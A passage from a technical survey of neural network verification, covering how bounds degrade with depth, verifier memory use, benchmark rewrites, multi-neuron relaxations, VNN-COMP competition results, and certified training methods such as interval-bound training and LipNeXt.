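| 2 | 0.00000006 | 0.00000006 |
| 4 | 5.64 | 3.98 |
| 6 | 792 | 750 |

At two layers the method needed no interval substitution, so its limits differ from CROWN's only by rounding error. At six layers the limits were still sound but nearly useless, because a lower limit that has dropped by 792 can show that an output is positive only if CROWN's own limit was above 792. These figures do not give a general rate of growth, because the networks also have different weights and the deeper ones had more places where intervals replaced linear bounds.

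Depth alone need not cause this. Troxell and colleagues built convolutional networks in which every layer shrinks a disturbance by at least a fixed proportion, and varied their depth and other settings. All five verifiers proved all 50 instances. Layers that shrink disturbances keep the intervals from widening. This fits Vorobyov and Ilyushin's formula, in which ρᵏ falls as layers are added if ρ is below 1.

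Width appears to hinder verification less than depth. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) varied each in turn in networks that classify small colour images. Increasing either one loosened the interval bounds, but depth loosened them more. Despite the looser bounds, wider networks trained with interval bounds achieved higher certified accuracy in every setting tested.

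The search tree also does not always grow with network size. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists a tree size of 163 for a two-layer digit classifier and 2,535 for a four-layer one. But for three convolutional networks, it lists 896 for the base version, 877 for a wider version and 366 for a deeper version. The properties being verified differed between networks, so this is not evidence that depth reduces the size of the tree.

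### Memory

A verifier needs much more memory than the network it analyses. For a fully connected network with d layers of width h, Vorobyov and Ilyushin estimate that CROWN's peak memory holds about

(d + C)·h² numbers,

where dh² is the weights and Ch² is the matrices of coefficients that CROWN carries back through the layers. Doubling the width should therefore roughly quadruple the total. In their measurements, going from a width of 4,096 to 8,192 with four layers raised the peak from 3.8 to 14.8 gigabytes. Doubling the depth to eight layers instead raised it to 16.7 gigabytes, more than the formula predicts. The formula leaves out buffers that the software allocates while it sets up the calculation, and these also grow with the model.

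Branch and bound changes what fills the memory. The verifier stores a slope for every combination of neuron, subproblem and output condition, so the total grows with the number of subproblems it handles at once:

| Network | Weights | Type of calculation | Peak memory on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, 262,144 neurons | about 4 GB | Linear bounds only | 26.8 GB |
| Large image classifier (ResNet) | about 95 MB | Adjustable slopes, no splitting needed | 4.6 GB |
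| Six-layer digit classifier | about 1.5 MB | Branch and bound | 1.5 GB |
| Small vision transformer | 0.3 MB | Branch and bound | 1.0 GB |

For the digit classifier, slopes took up nearly all of the memory and weights less than 0.1%. Cutting the number of subproblems in each batch from 4,096 to 512 reduced peak memory use from 1,537 to 212 megabytes. A verifier can therefore use less memory by processing subproblems in smaller batches, though it runs somewhat more slowly.

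The two middle rows also show that the size of the weights is a poor guide to how extensive the search will be. α-CROWN proved the large image classifier's property without any splitting. Vorobyov and Ilyushin stopped the search on the digit classifier after ten rounds and 49,888 subproblems. The properties were different, so these results don't show that the large network is more robust.

More GPUs help most with networks whose weights take up most of the memory. In tensor parallelism, each GPU stores and processes part of every layer. With two GPUs, this halved peak memory for the very wide network, to 13.5 gigabytes per GPU, but it also required the interval substitutions described above. Fully sharded data parallelism divides only the stored weights, and each GPU briefly reassembles one layer when needed. The output limits stayed identical to the last bit, and peak memory fell by 34 to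 39% on wide networks. It helped little during branch and bound, because the slopes were still not divided. On a medium-sized ResNet, the peak fell only from 960 to 930 megabytes per GPU. On the digit classifier, each GPU used 4 megabytes more than a single GPU would, because reassembling the weights needed extra space. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested no more than two GPUs, and name dividing the slopes as the next step.

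### Making the same function harder to verify

Comparisons between trained networks usually change several things together. In 2025, Li and Nguyen, in *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks*, held the network's function fixed and changed only how its layers express it. Their tool, ReluSplitter, rests on the identity t = ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t). Suppose a neuron receives z, and z always lies between two positive limits. The neuron is stable. ReluSplitter picks a number τ between those limits and replaces ReLU(z) with

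ReLU(ReLU(z − τ) − ReLU(τ − z) + τ)

This equals ReLU(z) for every z, but z − τ can now be positive or negative, so the two inner neurons are unstable. The tool can also scale the inner neurons, and it passes the outputs of untouched neurons through the extra layer unchanged.

Applied to the first neuron of the worked example with τ = 1, the rewrite gives

f(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(1 − x) + 1) − ReLU(x − 1)

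The function is the same, but the network now has three unstable neurons instead of one. The best upper bound that single-neuron linear bounds can give is now 1.5, so α-CROWN can no longer prove f(x) ≤ 1 without splitting. This is because, at x = 1, the relaxation lets the first copy of ReLU(x − 1) be ½ while the second copy is 0. One split at x = 1 would make all three neurons stable and allow the proof to succeed again.

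The rewrite also makes the network larger, so Li and Nguyen built a neutral version for comparison. It has the same added neurons and layers, but its settings create no extra instability. They selected properties that the verifiers could originally settle within a time limit, and took the median of five runs for each. On 41 properties of digit classifiers, the average running times relative to the original network were:

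| Verifier | Neutral rewrite, mean | Destabilising rewrite, mean | Destabilising rewrite, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1.07 | 12.6 | 1.10 |
| Marabou | 0.77 | 6.6 | 1.72 |
| NeuralSAT | 1.11 | 6.4 | 1.29 |
| nnenum | 1.58 | 7.5 | 4.73 |

Extra size had little effect on α,β-CROWN here, and Marabou became faster. Extra instability multiplied the average time, mostly because a minority of properties became very slow to verify. Many of the rest were so easy that start-up took most of the time in both runs. On convolutional networks and ResNets, Li and Nguyen set a 20-minute limit for 55 instances that had timed out, and the verifiers settled only seven.

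Both rewrites had exceptions. On one group of ResNets, the neutral rewrite alone made α,β-CROWN take about four times as long on average, although the median time barely changed. On the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, the destabilising rewrite did not slow α,β-CROWN on average. Those networks have only five inputs, so a verifier can divide the input ranges instead of splitting neurons, which may explain the result.

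The function itself stayed the same in these tests, including how smooth it is and how close it comes to an error. Part of the difficulty of a proof therefore comes from how a network represents its function. If a network is slow to verify, an engineer may be able to rewrite it in an equivalent form, as well as retrain it or buy more computing power.

### Bounding several neurons together

The relaxations described so far treat each neuron separately. If x in the worked example ranges from −1 to 2, both neurons are unstable, and the best lower limit these relaxations give for f is −⅓, even though f is never negative. The two neurons receive the same value with different constants added. Troxell and colleagues used many such pairs to make convolutional networks that are robust by construction. The five verifiers proved between 31 and 36 of 46 instances within ten minutes each.

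Better slopes cannot remove this weakness, because it is a mathematical limit. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) cites a theorem that even the tightest single-neuron relaxation cannot give exact bounds for any ReLU network that computes the larger of two inputs. Computing the maximum with a different ReLU network therefore won't help a verifier that uses only such relaxations.

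A multi-neuron relaxation adds constraints that link neurons. For the maximum network with inputs between 0 and 1, the useful constraint is

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) ≤ 1

This inequality directly implies that the output is at most 1. In the network with 20 copies, 20 such inequalities would replace more than a million cases. Mao and colleagues show more generally that a multi-neuron relaxation whose complexity does not grow with d gives exact limits for a simple network that computes the largest of d inputs.

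But they also prove that relaxations which treat a whole layer at once remain incomplete. Their example has two ReLU neurons in its first layer. These can output the pairs (2, 0) and (0, 2), but never the midpoint (1, 1). The next layer has four neurons, which compute

|u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|

from the first layer's outputs u₁ and u₂. The smallest value the network can produce is 1. A convex relaxation has to include every point between two points that it includes, so it admits (1, 1) and gives a lower limit of 0 or less. Mao and colleagues construct other networks in which the gap is as large as desired. The result extends to relaxations that cover any fixed number of layers together, and to sigmoid and tanh activations.

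Dividing the input set into convex pieces, as branch and bound does, restores exact limits. So does adding a polynomial number of suitable neurons without changing the function. The second method makes the network larger but easier to verify, the opposite of ReluSplitter's effect. It works only for multi-neuron relaxations, and the theorem does not guarantee that finding the right neurons or solving the larger relaxation will be quick.

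Generating joint constraints for every neuron takes a lot of computation, so Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, compute them for only two or three neurons at a time, chosen by a score that estimates where single-neuron bounds are weakest. The groups are small because the method generates 3ᵈ − 2d − 1 constraints for d neurons, which is 4 for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four.

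They added the method to the first bounding step of Marabou and tested it on 344 robustness properties of digit classifiers, with a time limit of almost four hours per property. Marabou settled 202 properties without joint constraints, 301 with constraints on the selected neurons, and 94 with constraints on nearly all neurons. The tightest bounds usually took too long to compute, but on one of the six networks, constraining nearly all neurons settled all 36 properties, compared with 29 when only the selected neurons were constrained.

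The same tests show that loose bounds can make a deeper network much harder to verify. At the same radius, ordinary Marabou settled 97 of 100 properties for a network with five layers of 100 neurons, but only 33 for one with eight layers of the same width. With joint constraints on a few neurons, which tighten the bounds, it settled 100 and 98 respectively. Most of the drop with depth therefore came from the bounding method.

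Tighter bounds can sometimes replace branching. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) reports a bounding method that, without branching, outperformed strong verifiers that could branch for 150 seconds per instance. The comparison covers only the benchmarks chosen for the study.

### Reusing work from earlier cases

Verifiers can also save time by reusing results from the cases they finish. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) describes BICCOS, a part of α,β-CROWN. When a branch ends in a proof, BICCOS identifies the combination of neuron states that led to the proof and adds an inequality that excludes that combination from other subproblems. A search can yield hundreds of useful inequalities. Clip-and-Verify uses linear constraints to discard parts of the input set that the verifier has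 already proved safe and to tighten the limits on neurons. Kaulen and colleagues report that Clip-and-Verify cut both the size of the problem and the running time by more than half on networks that certify the stability of a control system.

Ren and colleagues reduce the work within each branch by checking limits less often. Limits usually improve with every split until they are good enough to complete the proof, so checking them after each split is wasteful. Their method splits several neurons at once, then searches back for the point where the proof first succeeds. Across 500 problems on five networks, it reduced average running time by 17 to 30%.

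Many tasks require a series of related proofs about one network. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that stores conflicts, which are combinations of neuron states that it has shown cannot occur in any violation of the property. A conflict remains valid for a new problem if the network is the same and neither the input set nor the set of forbidden outputs has grown. The verifier can therefore reuse conflicts from a proof attempt at radius 0.05 in an attempt at 0.03, but not in one at 0.07.

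In a test on 491 problems from the design of a spacecraft docking controller, all of which required dividing the input set, reusing conflicts cut the average time from 84 to 44 seconds. In another test, the verifier searched for the largest radius, to within 0.001, at which a digit classifier stays robust. Reuse cut the average time from 316 to 234 seconds and raised the number of images with an answer from 160 to 185 out of 1,000. The classifier has only two layers of 256 neurons, about 270,000 parameters. But to find this radius, the verifier must work close to the point where the property fails, and there it usually ran out of time even on a network this small.

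## Competition results from 275 to 138 million parameters

The annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, runs the same verifiers on networks of very different sizes. In 2026 the networks ranged from a 275-parameter model of a drone and its controller to an image classifier with 138 million parameters. On every problem about these two networks, the best tool either proved the property or found a counterexample. Its weakest results were on networks of intermediate size, including transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters.

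### How the competition works

The competition groups related instances into benchmarks. According to the VNN-COMP website, anyone proposing a benchmark must supply the networks, the properties and a way to generate instances from a random seed. Tool developers fix their settings before they see the final instances. They also vote on the benchmarks. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the participants vote for it, and the extended track if fewer do but at least one does. Ladner and colleagues report that in 2026 the regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, and the extended track had six with 245.

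Proposers set the time limits, but the rules cap their total at six hours per benchmark, so a proposer can offer a few instances with long limits or many with short ones. The organisers run every tool on rented Amazon servers of equal cost. Developers choose the type of server, and ten of the 13 tools in 2026 used one with a single 24-gigabyte GPU. The other three used one with more processors and no GPU.

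Proofs and counterexamples earn equal points. The organisers then rescale each benchmark so that the tool with the most points gets 100, which gives a benchmark with 12 instances the same weight as one with 1,080. A tool can therefore score 100 without settling every instance, as α,β-CROWN did on one benchmark after settling 63% of them. The share of instances settled is a better measure of what verifiers can do.

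That share measures how hard the properties are to settle, not how safe the networks are. The safeNLP benchmark uses sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each. Two tools settled all 1,080 instances within the 20-second limit, but 662 of the properties were false.

### The results

The table shows each year's best result from a tool with sound guarantees. The 2025 figures come from Kaulen and colleagues, and the 2026 figures from Ladner and colleagues. The time limits are averages for 2026.

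| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Property | Time limit | Settled, 2025 | Settled, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU | 275 | 6 | Stability of a drone controller | about 27 s | 80 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| cersyve | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | Safety of control systems in every allowed state | about 90 s | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Correct collision-avoidance advice | 116 s | 186 of 186 | 186 of 186 |
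| ViT | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Image robustness at 1/255 | 100 s | 125 of 200 (62.5%) | 123 of 200 (61.5%) |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | Image robustness | 100 s | 129 of 200 (64.5%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | Image robustness | 100 s | 175 of 200 (87.5%) | 178 of 200 (89%) |
| MetaRoom | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | Same answer after a tiny camera movement | 3.5 min | 99 of 100 | 99 of 100 |
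| TLL Verify Bench | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | Output above or below a threshold | 10 min | 32 of 32 | 32 of 32 |
| cGAN | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | Generated image matches the requested distance | 17 min | 21 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | one pixel to 150,528 values | Image robustness | 20 min | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 |

The table leaves out two higher results. In 2025 the tool NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 instances. NNV has a method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, and 19 of its answers conflicted with other tools' counterexamples once the organisers allowed for small rounding errors. In 2026 the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 ViT instances. Nobody has refuted any of these proofs, but the proposers had already removed nearly all instances with known counterexamples, so a tool that always answered "proved" would have done equally well. The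 organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but tools do not yet have to submit proofs that others can check.

The best tools settled every property at 275 parameters and at 138 million, and had the most trouble at around 70,000, so difficulty did not consistently rise or fall with parameter count. PyRAT and NeuralSAT, which finished third and fourth in 2026, each proved 15 of the 18 properties of the 138-million-parameter VGGNet16, but none of the 68 true properties of the 275-parameter LSNC-ReLU network. However, they had far less time for each LSNC-ReLU property.

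SuperSimple, Konstantin Kaulen's deliberately basic entrant, helps separate easy instances from hard ones. It searches for a counterexample and then tries bound propagation, with no branching. On malware classifiers with up to 1.5 million parameters and about 4,000 inputs, it proved 120 of the 121 true properties. On the 13,000-parameter ACAS Xu networks it proved 54 of 139, and on the even smaller cersyve networks it proved none of six. Across the regular track it settled 46% of the instances.

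Network size does limit which tools can compete. All 13 tools settled some ACAS Xu instances in 2026, but only four settled any for VGGNet16, and some of the other nine had entered every benchmark. A tool must manage memory well to handle a very large network at all, however easy the property is. However, only four tools settled any LSNC-ReLU instances, and only two of those settled more than nine of the 80.

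### Input dimension, architecture and perturbation size

Low input dimension predicts success better than low parameter count does. In 2026, the best tools settled every instance except one from cGAN in the benchmarks with at most six varying inputs. These networks ranged from 275 parameters to 68 million, but all had few enough inputs for a verifier to divide the input ranges.

A high input dimension is a less reliable predictor of failure. ViT and CIFAR-100 both have 3,072 inputs, and the best tools settled about 62% of the ViT instances and 80% of the CIFAR-100 instances. TinyImageNet has three times as many inputs, but the best tools settled 89% of its instances. The malware classifiers have about 4,000 inputs, and α,β-CROWN settled all 150 of their instances. Bound propagation does not have to divide the inputs if its first set of limits is tight enough.

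Architecture may explain some of the difference between the ViT and CIFAR-100 results. The ViT networks are transformers, while the CIFAR-100 networks are convolutional and have at least 30 times as many parameters. Attention is harder to bound than layers of ReLUs and fixed weights.

Two details weaken this comparison. The CIFAR-100 benchmark contains counterexamples, which are often quick to find, while the ViT benchmark has almost none. Excluding the instances it refuted, α,β-CROWN proved 127 of 167 CIFAR-100 properties (76%) in 2026, still a larger share than on ViT. But in 2025 it proved only 100 of 171 (58%), a slightly smaller share than on ViT. The networks also differed in training, which used CROWN's bounds for CIFAR-100 and mainly simulated attacks for ViT. Training with CROWN's bounds tends to make a network easier to bound.

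A transformer is not necessarily hard to verify either. Some of the cGAN networks contain one, and the tools settled nearly all of the instances on those networks, which have only five inputs. By contrast, no tool has proved any property of a set of traffic-sign classifiers whose weights take only two values, although most of those properties turned out to be false.

The amount of input change that a property allows also appears to matter. The best tools settled 99 of 100 MetaRoom instances, even though some of MetaRoom's networks are larger than the CIFAR-100 ones and all have more inputs. The camera movements in MetaRoom are tiny, either around a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or backwards or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees, so each pixel can vary only within a narrow range.

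But a larger radius does not always make verification slower. For a new 2026 benchmark, Kaulen trained two image classifiers with the same architecture, each to be robust at a different radius, and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 properties of each. At a radius of 2/255, 6.6% of attempts reached the 1,000-second limit, compared with 1.3% at 8/255. The difference in training may explain this. A larger radius also makes more properties false, which a verifier can often show quickly.

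None of these comparisons changes one factor while holding the others fixed. The evidence is strongest for input dimension, because the pattern at six inputs or fewer holds across very different networks and properties. Architecture and perturbation size plausibly explain particular results, but the competition provides no general rule for either.

### What distorts the comparison

Proposers often shrink networks so that verifiers can handle them. The transformers in the ViT benchmark have two or three layers, three attention heads and a simpler form of normalisation than usual. They classify only about 60% of test images correctly on a ten-class task. The Yolo object-detection benchmark replaces most of the original detector with a much smaller network. The CIFAR-100 benchmark omits two of the four networks from an earlier edition. The results for these benchmarks therefore don't show how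 verifiers would perform on full-sized versions.

Proposers also remove easy instances. For ViT, they discarded every image for which a strong attack found a counterexample or basic bound propagation found a proof. The 61.5% is therefore a share of the harder images that remained, and α,β-CROWN could settle a larger share of all test images. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the proposers also discarded images that CROWN alone could verify, but kept some with counterexamples.

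Percentages from benchmarks with different selection rules cannot be compared directly. Kaulen's benchmark for 2026 was drawn from 60,000 properties across six image classifiers, of which α,β-CROWN settled 95% within 1,000 seconds each. Kaulen selected 60 for the competition, including 18 that had timed out and another 18 that had taken more than 100 seconds. Of these 60, the same tool settled 38, or 63%, with an average limit of six minutes.

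The VGGNet16 result needs particular caution because some of its properties allow only one pixel to change. The benchmark's description omits how many of the 18 instances have this limit and how much each value can change. Proving that altering one pixel cannot change the answer of a network with 138 million parameters is a real result, but it is a much weaker guarantee than robustness to changes across the whole image.

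Eighteen instances are also too few to give a precise success rate. If they were a random sample, a tool that fails on one such instance in ten would still settle all 18 about 15% of the time. The same problem affects cersyve, with 12 instances, and cGAN, with 21.

Average time limits per instance also varied widely in 2026, from about 27 seconds for LSNC-ReLU and 100 seconds for ViT to 20 minutes for VGGNet16. Longer limits might have raised the ViT result, and shorter ones might have lowered the VGGNet16 result.

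Competitors often choose the networks and limits. The α,β-CROWN team proposed LSNC-ReLU, ViT, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. Stanley Bak, who helped develop the second-placed tool, Vibecheck, proposed VGGNet16 and co-proposed cGAN. Developers can tune their tools for each benchmark, and those who designed the benchmark may have an advantage. The best result on a benchmark could therefore be better than an engineer would get with default settings on an unfamiliar network.

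Comparisons between years have a similar weakness, since a new random seed can produce different instances. Ladner and colleagues' ideas for future editions include benchmarks designed to track progress from year to year. The rise on CIFAR-100 from 64.5% to 80% is large enough to suggest a real improvement in the tools, but the differences of a percentage point or two on ViT and TinyImageNet are too small to suggest one.

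These distortions make the exact percentages unreliable, but parameter count alone still does not explain why tools that could verify one network failed on another with 275 parameters, about 500,000 times smaller. The time limits could be part of the reason, but even then the number of parameters would not determine how much computation a proof needs.

### ACAS Xu since 2017

ACAS Xu is the benchmark with the longest record. It consists of 45 networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers, five inputs that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, and five outputs. Each output is a score for one piece of advice, such as "clear of conflict" or "strong left", and the system gives the advice with the lowest score.

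Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks when they introduced Reluplex in 2017. One requires that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The competition checks four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, which makes 4 × 45 + 6 = 186 instances.

The original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some attempts never finished. The competition now allows 116 seconds for each instance, which the organisers chose so that all 186 instances would fit into six hours. In 2026 three tools settled every instance within that limit. They proved 139 of the properties and found counterexamples to the other 47.

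Many of the proofs take much less time than the limit. PyRAT proved each of the first 45 instances in 1.1 to 2.8 seconds. Faster hardware explains only part of the improvement since 2017, because in 2025 a tool called nnenum settled all 186 instances on a server without a GPU.

The networks have the same 13,000 parameters as in 2017, so the shorter proof times came from better methods and faster computers. A size limit measured with one generation of verifiers may therefore be out of date within a few years. Writing a competitive verifier has also become easier. Two researchers created Vibecheck, another of the three tools that settled all 186 instances, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent.

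Verification of ACAS Xu has since become available in commercial engineering software. The 2026 version of MATLAB includes MathWorks' worked example *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*, which is one step in a longer tutorial on verifying and deploying these networks.

Researchers have meanwhile moved on to harder questions about the same networks. In 2026 the competition adopted a new format that can express properties relating several networks, or several runs of one network. Two new benchmarks apply it to ACAS Xu. On one, α,β-CROWN settled all 50 instances and the next best tool settled 40. The other tests monotonicity (whether an output moves consistently in one direction as an input increases), and four tools found counterexamples to all 50 properties. Small networks that verifiers can analyse in seconds may still lack properties an engineer would want.

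### The distance to language models

VGGNet16, with 138 million parameters, is slightly larger than the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Current models are far larger. Kimi K2, which Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGGNet16. Even at one byte per parameter, its weights would fill more than 40 of the GPUs that most competitors used, and a verifier would need additional memory to store bounds.

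This ratio understates the gap, because VGGNet16 is a convolutional network and language models are transformers. The transformers in the ViT benchmark have at most 76,000 parameters, and verifiers still leave over a third of the benchmark's instances without a confirmed answer. Kimi K2 has about 13 million times as many parameters. The cGAN benchmark includes larger networks with transformer parts, but only five of their inputs vary, whereas every word in a language model's input can change.

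Of the competition's benchmarks, safeNLP comes closest to language, but it does not verify a language model either. A pretrained model, Sentence-BERT, converts each sentence into a list of numbers, which is shortened to 30. The verifier checks only the small classifier that receives those 30 numbers, so its proofs do not cover the conversion from words to numbers.

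## Networks trained to be certified

The verifiers in the competition analyse networks that are already trained. Developers can also train a network so that a short calculation is enough to certify it. They can either train it on interval bounds or build it from layers that cannot amplify a change in the input. Researchers have used the second method to certify image classifiers with two billion parameters, and certified accuracy mostly rose as the networks grew. Both methods reduce ordinary accuracy.

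### Training on interval bounds

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's scores are on the training examples. To make a network robust, developers try to reduce the worst loss that any permitted change to the input could cause. Computing that worst loss exactly is too hard, so adversarial training estimates it by attacking the network with small input changes chosen to raise the loss. An attack may miss the most harmful change, so the estimate is only a lower limit on the worst loss, as Brau, Piras and colleagues point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on certifiable networks.

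Interval-bound training uses an upper limit instead. For each training image, it runs interval bound propagation to get an interval for each class's score, then computes the loss from the least favourable scores in those intervals, which are the lowest for the correct class and the highest for every other class.

Suppose an image shows a cat and, within the perturbation radius, the score for "cat" lies between 1.0 and 4.0 and the score for "dog" lies between −0.5 and 2.5. In the worst case these intervals allow, cat scores 1.0 and dog scores 2.5, so they give no certificate, even if the network never confuses the two. Training adjusts the weights to narrow the intervals. Once the ranges are 1.8 to 2.6 for cat and 0.2 to 1.1 for dog, cat's lowest possible score is above dog's highest, and the calculation used to train the network also certifies it.

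Because interval bounds are loose, this training also penalises networks that are already robust, which can make them less accurate. SABR reduces this problem by using smaller intervals that cover only part of the permitted inputs. In *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification*, Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2024) replace intervals with zonotopes, shapes that also record how neurons vary together. They train the network to keep the zonotope of possible outputs small.

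### One architecture, several training methods

Koller and colleagues compared these methods on a single convolutional design with six layers. For certification they allowed one zonotope calculation per image, with no branching. The results for small colour photographs (the CIFAR-10 dataset), with every pixel value free to change by 2/255, were:

| Training method | Correct | Still correct under attack | Certified |
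|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (TRADES) | 83.0% | 67.4% | 0% |
| Interval bounds | 46.5% | 42.1% | 36.8% |
| SABR | 54.2% | 48.0% | 40.0% |
| Set-based | 63.9% | 55.2% | 37.8% |

The network has the same size in every row, yet certified accuracy ranges from zero to 40%. The adversarially trained network, which scored zero, withstood attacks on two thirds of the images, more than any of the others, so its score does not mean that it is fragile. A verifier that branches might certify some of those images, but it would take much longer. Koller and colleagues needed about 30 minutes to check 10,000 images of handwritten digits with their single calculation. They cite times of up to 34 hours for earlier work that used branching to verify digit classifiers.

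Certification rates depended as much on the task as on the training. On handwritten digits, at a radius of 0.1, interval-bound training certified 95.6% of images and lowered ordinary accuracy by less than two percentage points. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of photographs, every method certified less than 4% of images on average, although the radius was smaller, at 1/255.

The CORA benchmark in VNN-COMP, which the same research group proposed, also uses a fixed architecture. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the network has seven layers of 250 ReLU neurons and is trained on three image datasets using ordinary, interval-bound and set-based training. It has 575,000 parameters for digit images and 1.1 million for colour images, which have more input values.

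The competition's totals combine the three training methods, so they do not measure how much each one helped. Most of the properties were false. In 2025 the best tool found counterexamples for 131 of the 180 instances, proved 22, and left 27 unsettled. All six tools that entered proved between 19 and 22 properties, so a stronger verifier added few proofs. On the benchmark's small networks, certified accuracy was low mainly because of real counterexamples, which better proof methods cannot remove.

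### Networks with a limited Lipschitz constant

Interval-bound training encourages a network to have tight bounds. Lipschitz-bounded networks have a bound built into their structure. A function f has Lipschitz constant K if, for any two inputs x and x′,

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ K · ‖x − x′‖,

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the inputs. Take a classifier with two classes that chooses one when f is positive and the other when f is negative. To change its answer, an input has to bring f to zero, which means changing it by at least |f(x)|. A move of length r can change f by at most K · r. The answer therefore cannot change within a radius of

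|f(x)| / K.

If f(x) = 0.6 and K = 2, the certified radius is 0.3. With more than two classes, Brau and colleagues give the radius as the margin divided by √2 · K. The √2 appears because one change to the input can raise one score while lowering another. With K = 1, a margin of 0.5 gives a radius of about 0.35.

The network produces the margin whenever it classifies an image, so a certificate requires one run of the network and one division. Certifying an answer therefore takes about as much computation as producing it, however large the network is. A deployed system could issue a certificate with each answer.

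Distance here is usually Euclidean, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. A radius of 36/255 allows one value to change by 36 brightness steps, or all 3,072 values of a small colour image to change by about 0.65 of a step each. Most properties in the competition instead limit each value separately, so certified accuracies for the two kinds of radius are not directly comparable.

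An ordinary network built from standard layers other than attention also has a Lipschitz constant, but nobody knows its value. Multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper limit, usually a very loose one. Twenty layers with a constant of 2 each give a limit of about a million, and a margin of 10 would then certify a radius of only 0.000007. Semidefinite programming, a form of optimisation over matrices, gives tighter limits. But Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025) note in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* that the computation it requires grows with the cube of the number of neurons, so doubling the neurons multiplies the computation by about eight.

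If every layer has a constant of at most 1, the product is at most 1 at any depth. Layers that merely shrink differences would satisfy this condition, but they would also shrink the margins. Twenty layers that each shrink differences by 10% leave only 12% of the original difference. Designers therefore prefer orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve distances exactly. A matrix W is orthogonal if WᵀW is the identity matrix, and Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, give the short proof:

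‖Wx − Wy‖² = (x − y)ᵀWᵀW(x − y) = ‖x − y‖².

### How LipNeXt works

Keeping large matrices orthogonal during training takes a lot of computation, and most Lipschitz-bounded networks before 2026 had at most 32 million parameters. Adding parameters did not reliably improve certified accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, at a radius of 36/255, one design reached a certified accuracy of 23.2% with 1.1 billion parameters, while another reached 24.7% with 39 million. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, January 2026) describes an architecture scaled to two billion parameters. On the same test, the architecture reached 32.0% with 64 million parameters and 35.0% with 256 million.

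Earlier methods typically stored an unrestricted matrix and converted it into an orthogonal one at every training step. LipNeXt updates the orthogonal matrix directly. It multiplies the current matrix by exp(A), where A is a small matrix whose transpose is −A. The exponential of such a matrix is always orthogonal, so the product is too. Computing the exponential exactly is slow, but the steps are small enough for a few terms of its series to suffice:

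exp(A) ≈ I + A + A²/2.

In two dimensions, A describes a rotation. For an angle of 0.03 radians, the shortened series stretches distances by about one part in ten million. Ten thousand such steps would stretch them by 0.1%. LipNeXt therefore replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one at the end of each pass through the training data. It also uses more terms of the series when A is larger.

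Image networks must combine information from neighbouring positions, which convolutional networks do with weighted sums. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel, with the image's edges wrapped around, preserves all distances only if it has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and possibly flips the sign of its values. LipNeXt therefore shifts a quarter of its channels by one position, split equally among four directions, and leaves the rest in place. Without the shifts, accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 85.0% to 62.2%. Shifting every channel lowers it to 79.0%, possibly because information about position is lost.

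One layer of LipNeXt computes

Z = σ(M Rᵀ S(R(X + p)) + b).

R and M are orthogonal matrices, S is the shift, p marks each position in the image, b contains the biases, and σ takes the absolute value of some channels. None of these steps can increase the distance between two inputs, so the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Hu and colleagues left out attention because its Lipschitz constant is hard to control, so their result does not extend to the transformers used in language models.

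### What happened as LipNeXt grew

To isolate the effect of size, Hu and colleagues trained versions of LipNeXt on 400 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and certified them at a radius of 1. The table compares each doubling of the width with a quadrupling of the depth, which gives about the same number of parameters.

| Parameters | Width, with 32 layers | Correct | Certified | Layers, with width 2,048 | Correct | Certified |
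|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million | 1,024 | 40.5% | 22.9% | 8 | 30.7% | 22.4% |
| 128 million | 1,456 | 43.5% | 24.5% | 16 | 43.5% | 24.7% |
| 256 million | 2,048 | 45.8% | 26.2% | 32 | 45.8% | 26.2% |
| 512 million | 2,896 | 48.5% | 28.2% | 64 | 47.0% | 26.9% |
| 1 billion | 4,096 | 51.7% | 30.0% | 128 | 47.5% | 26.8% |

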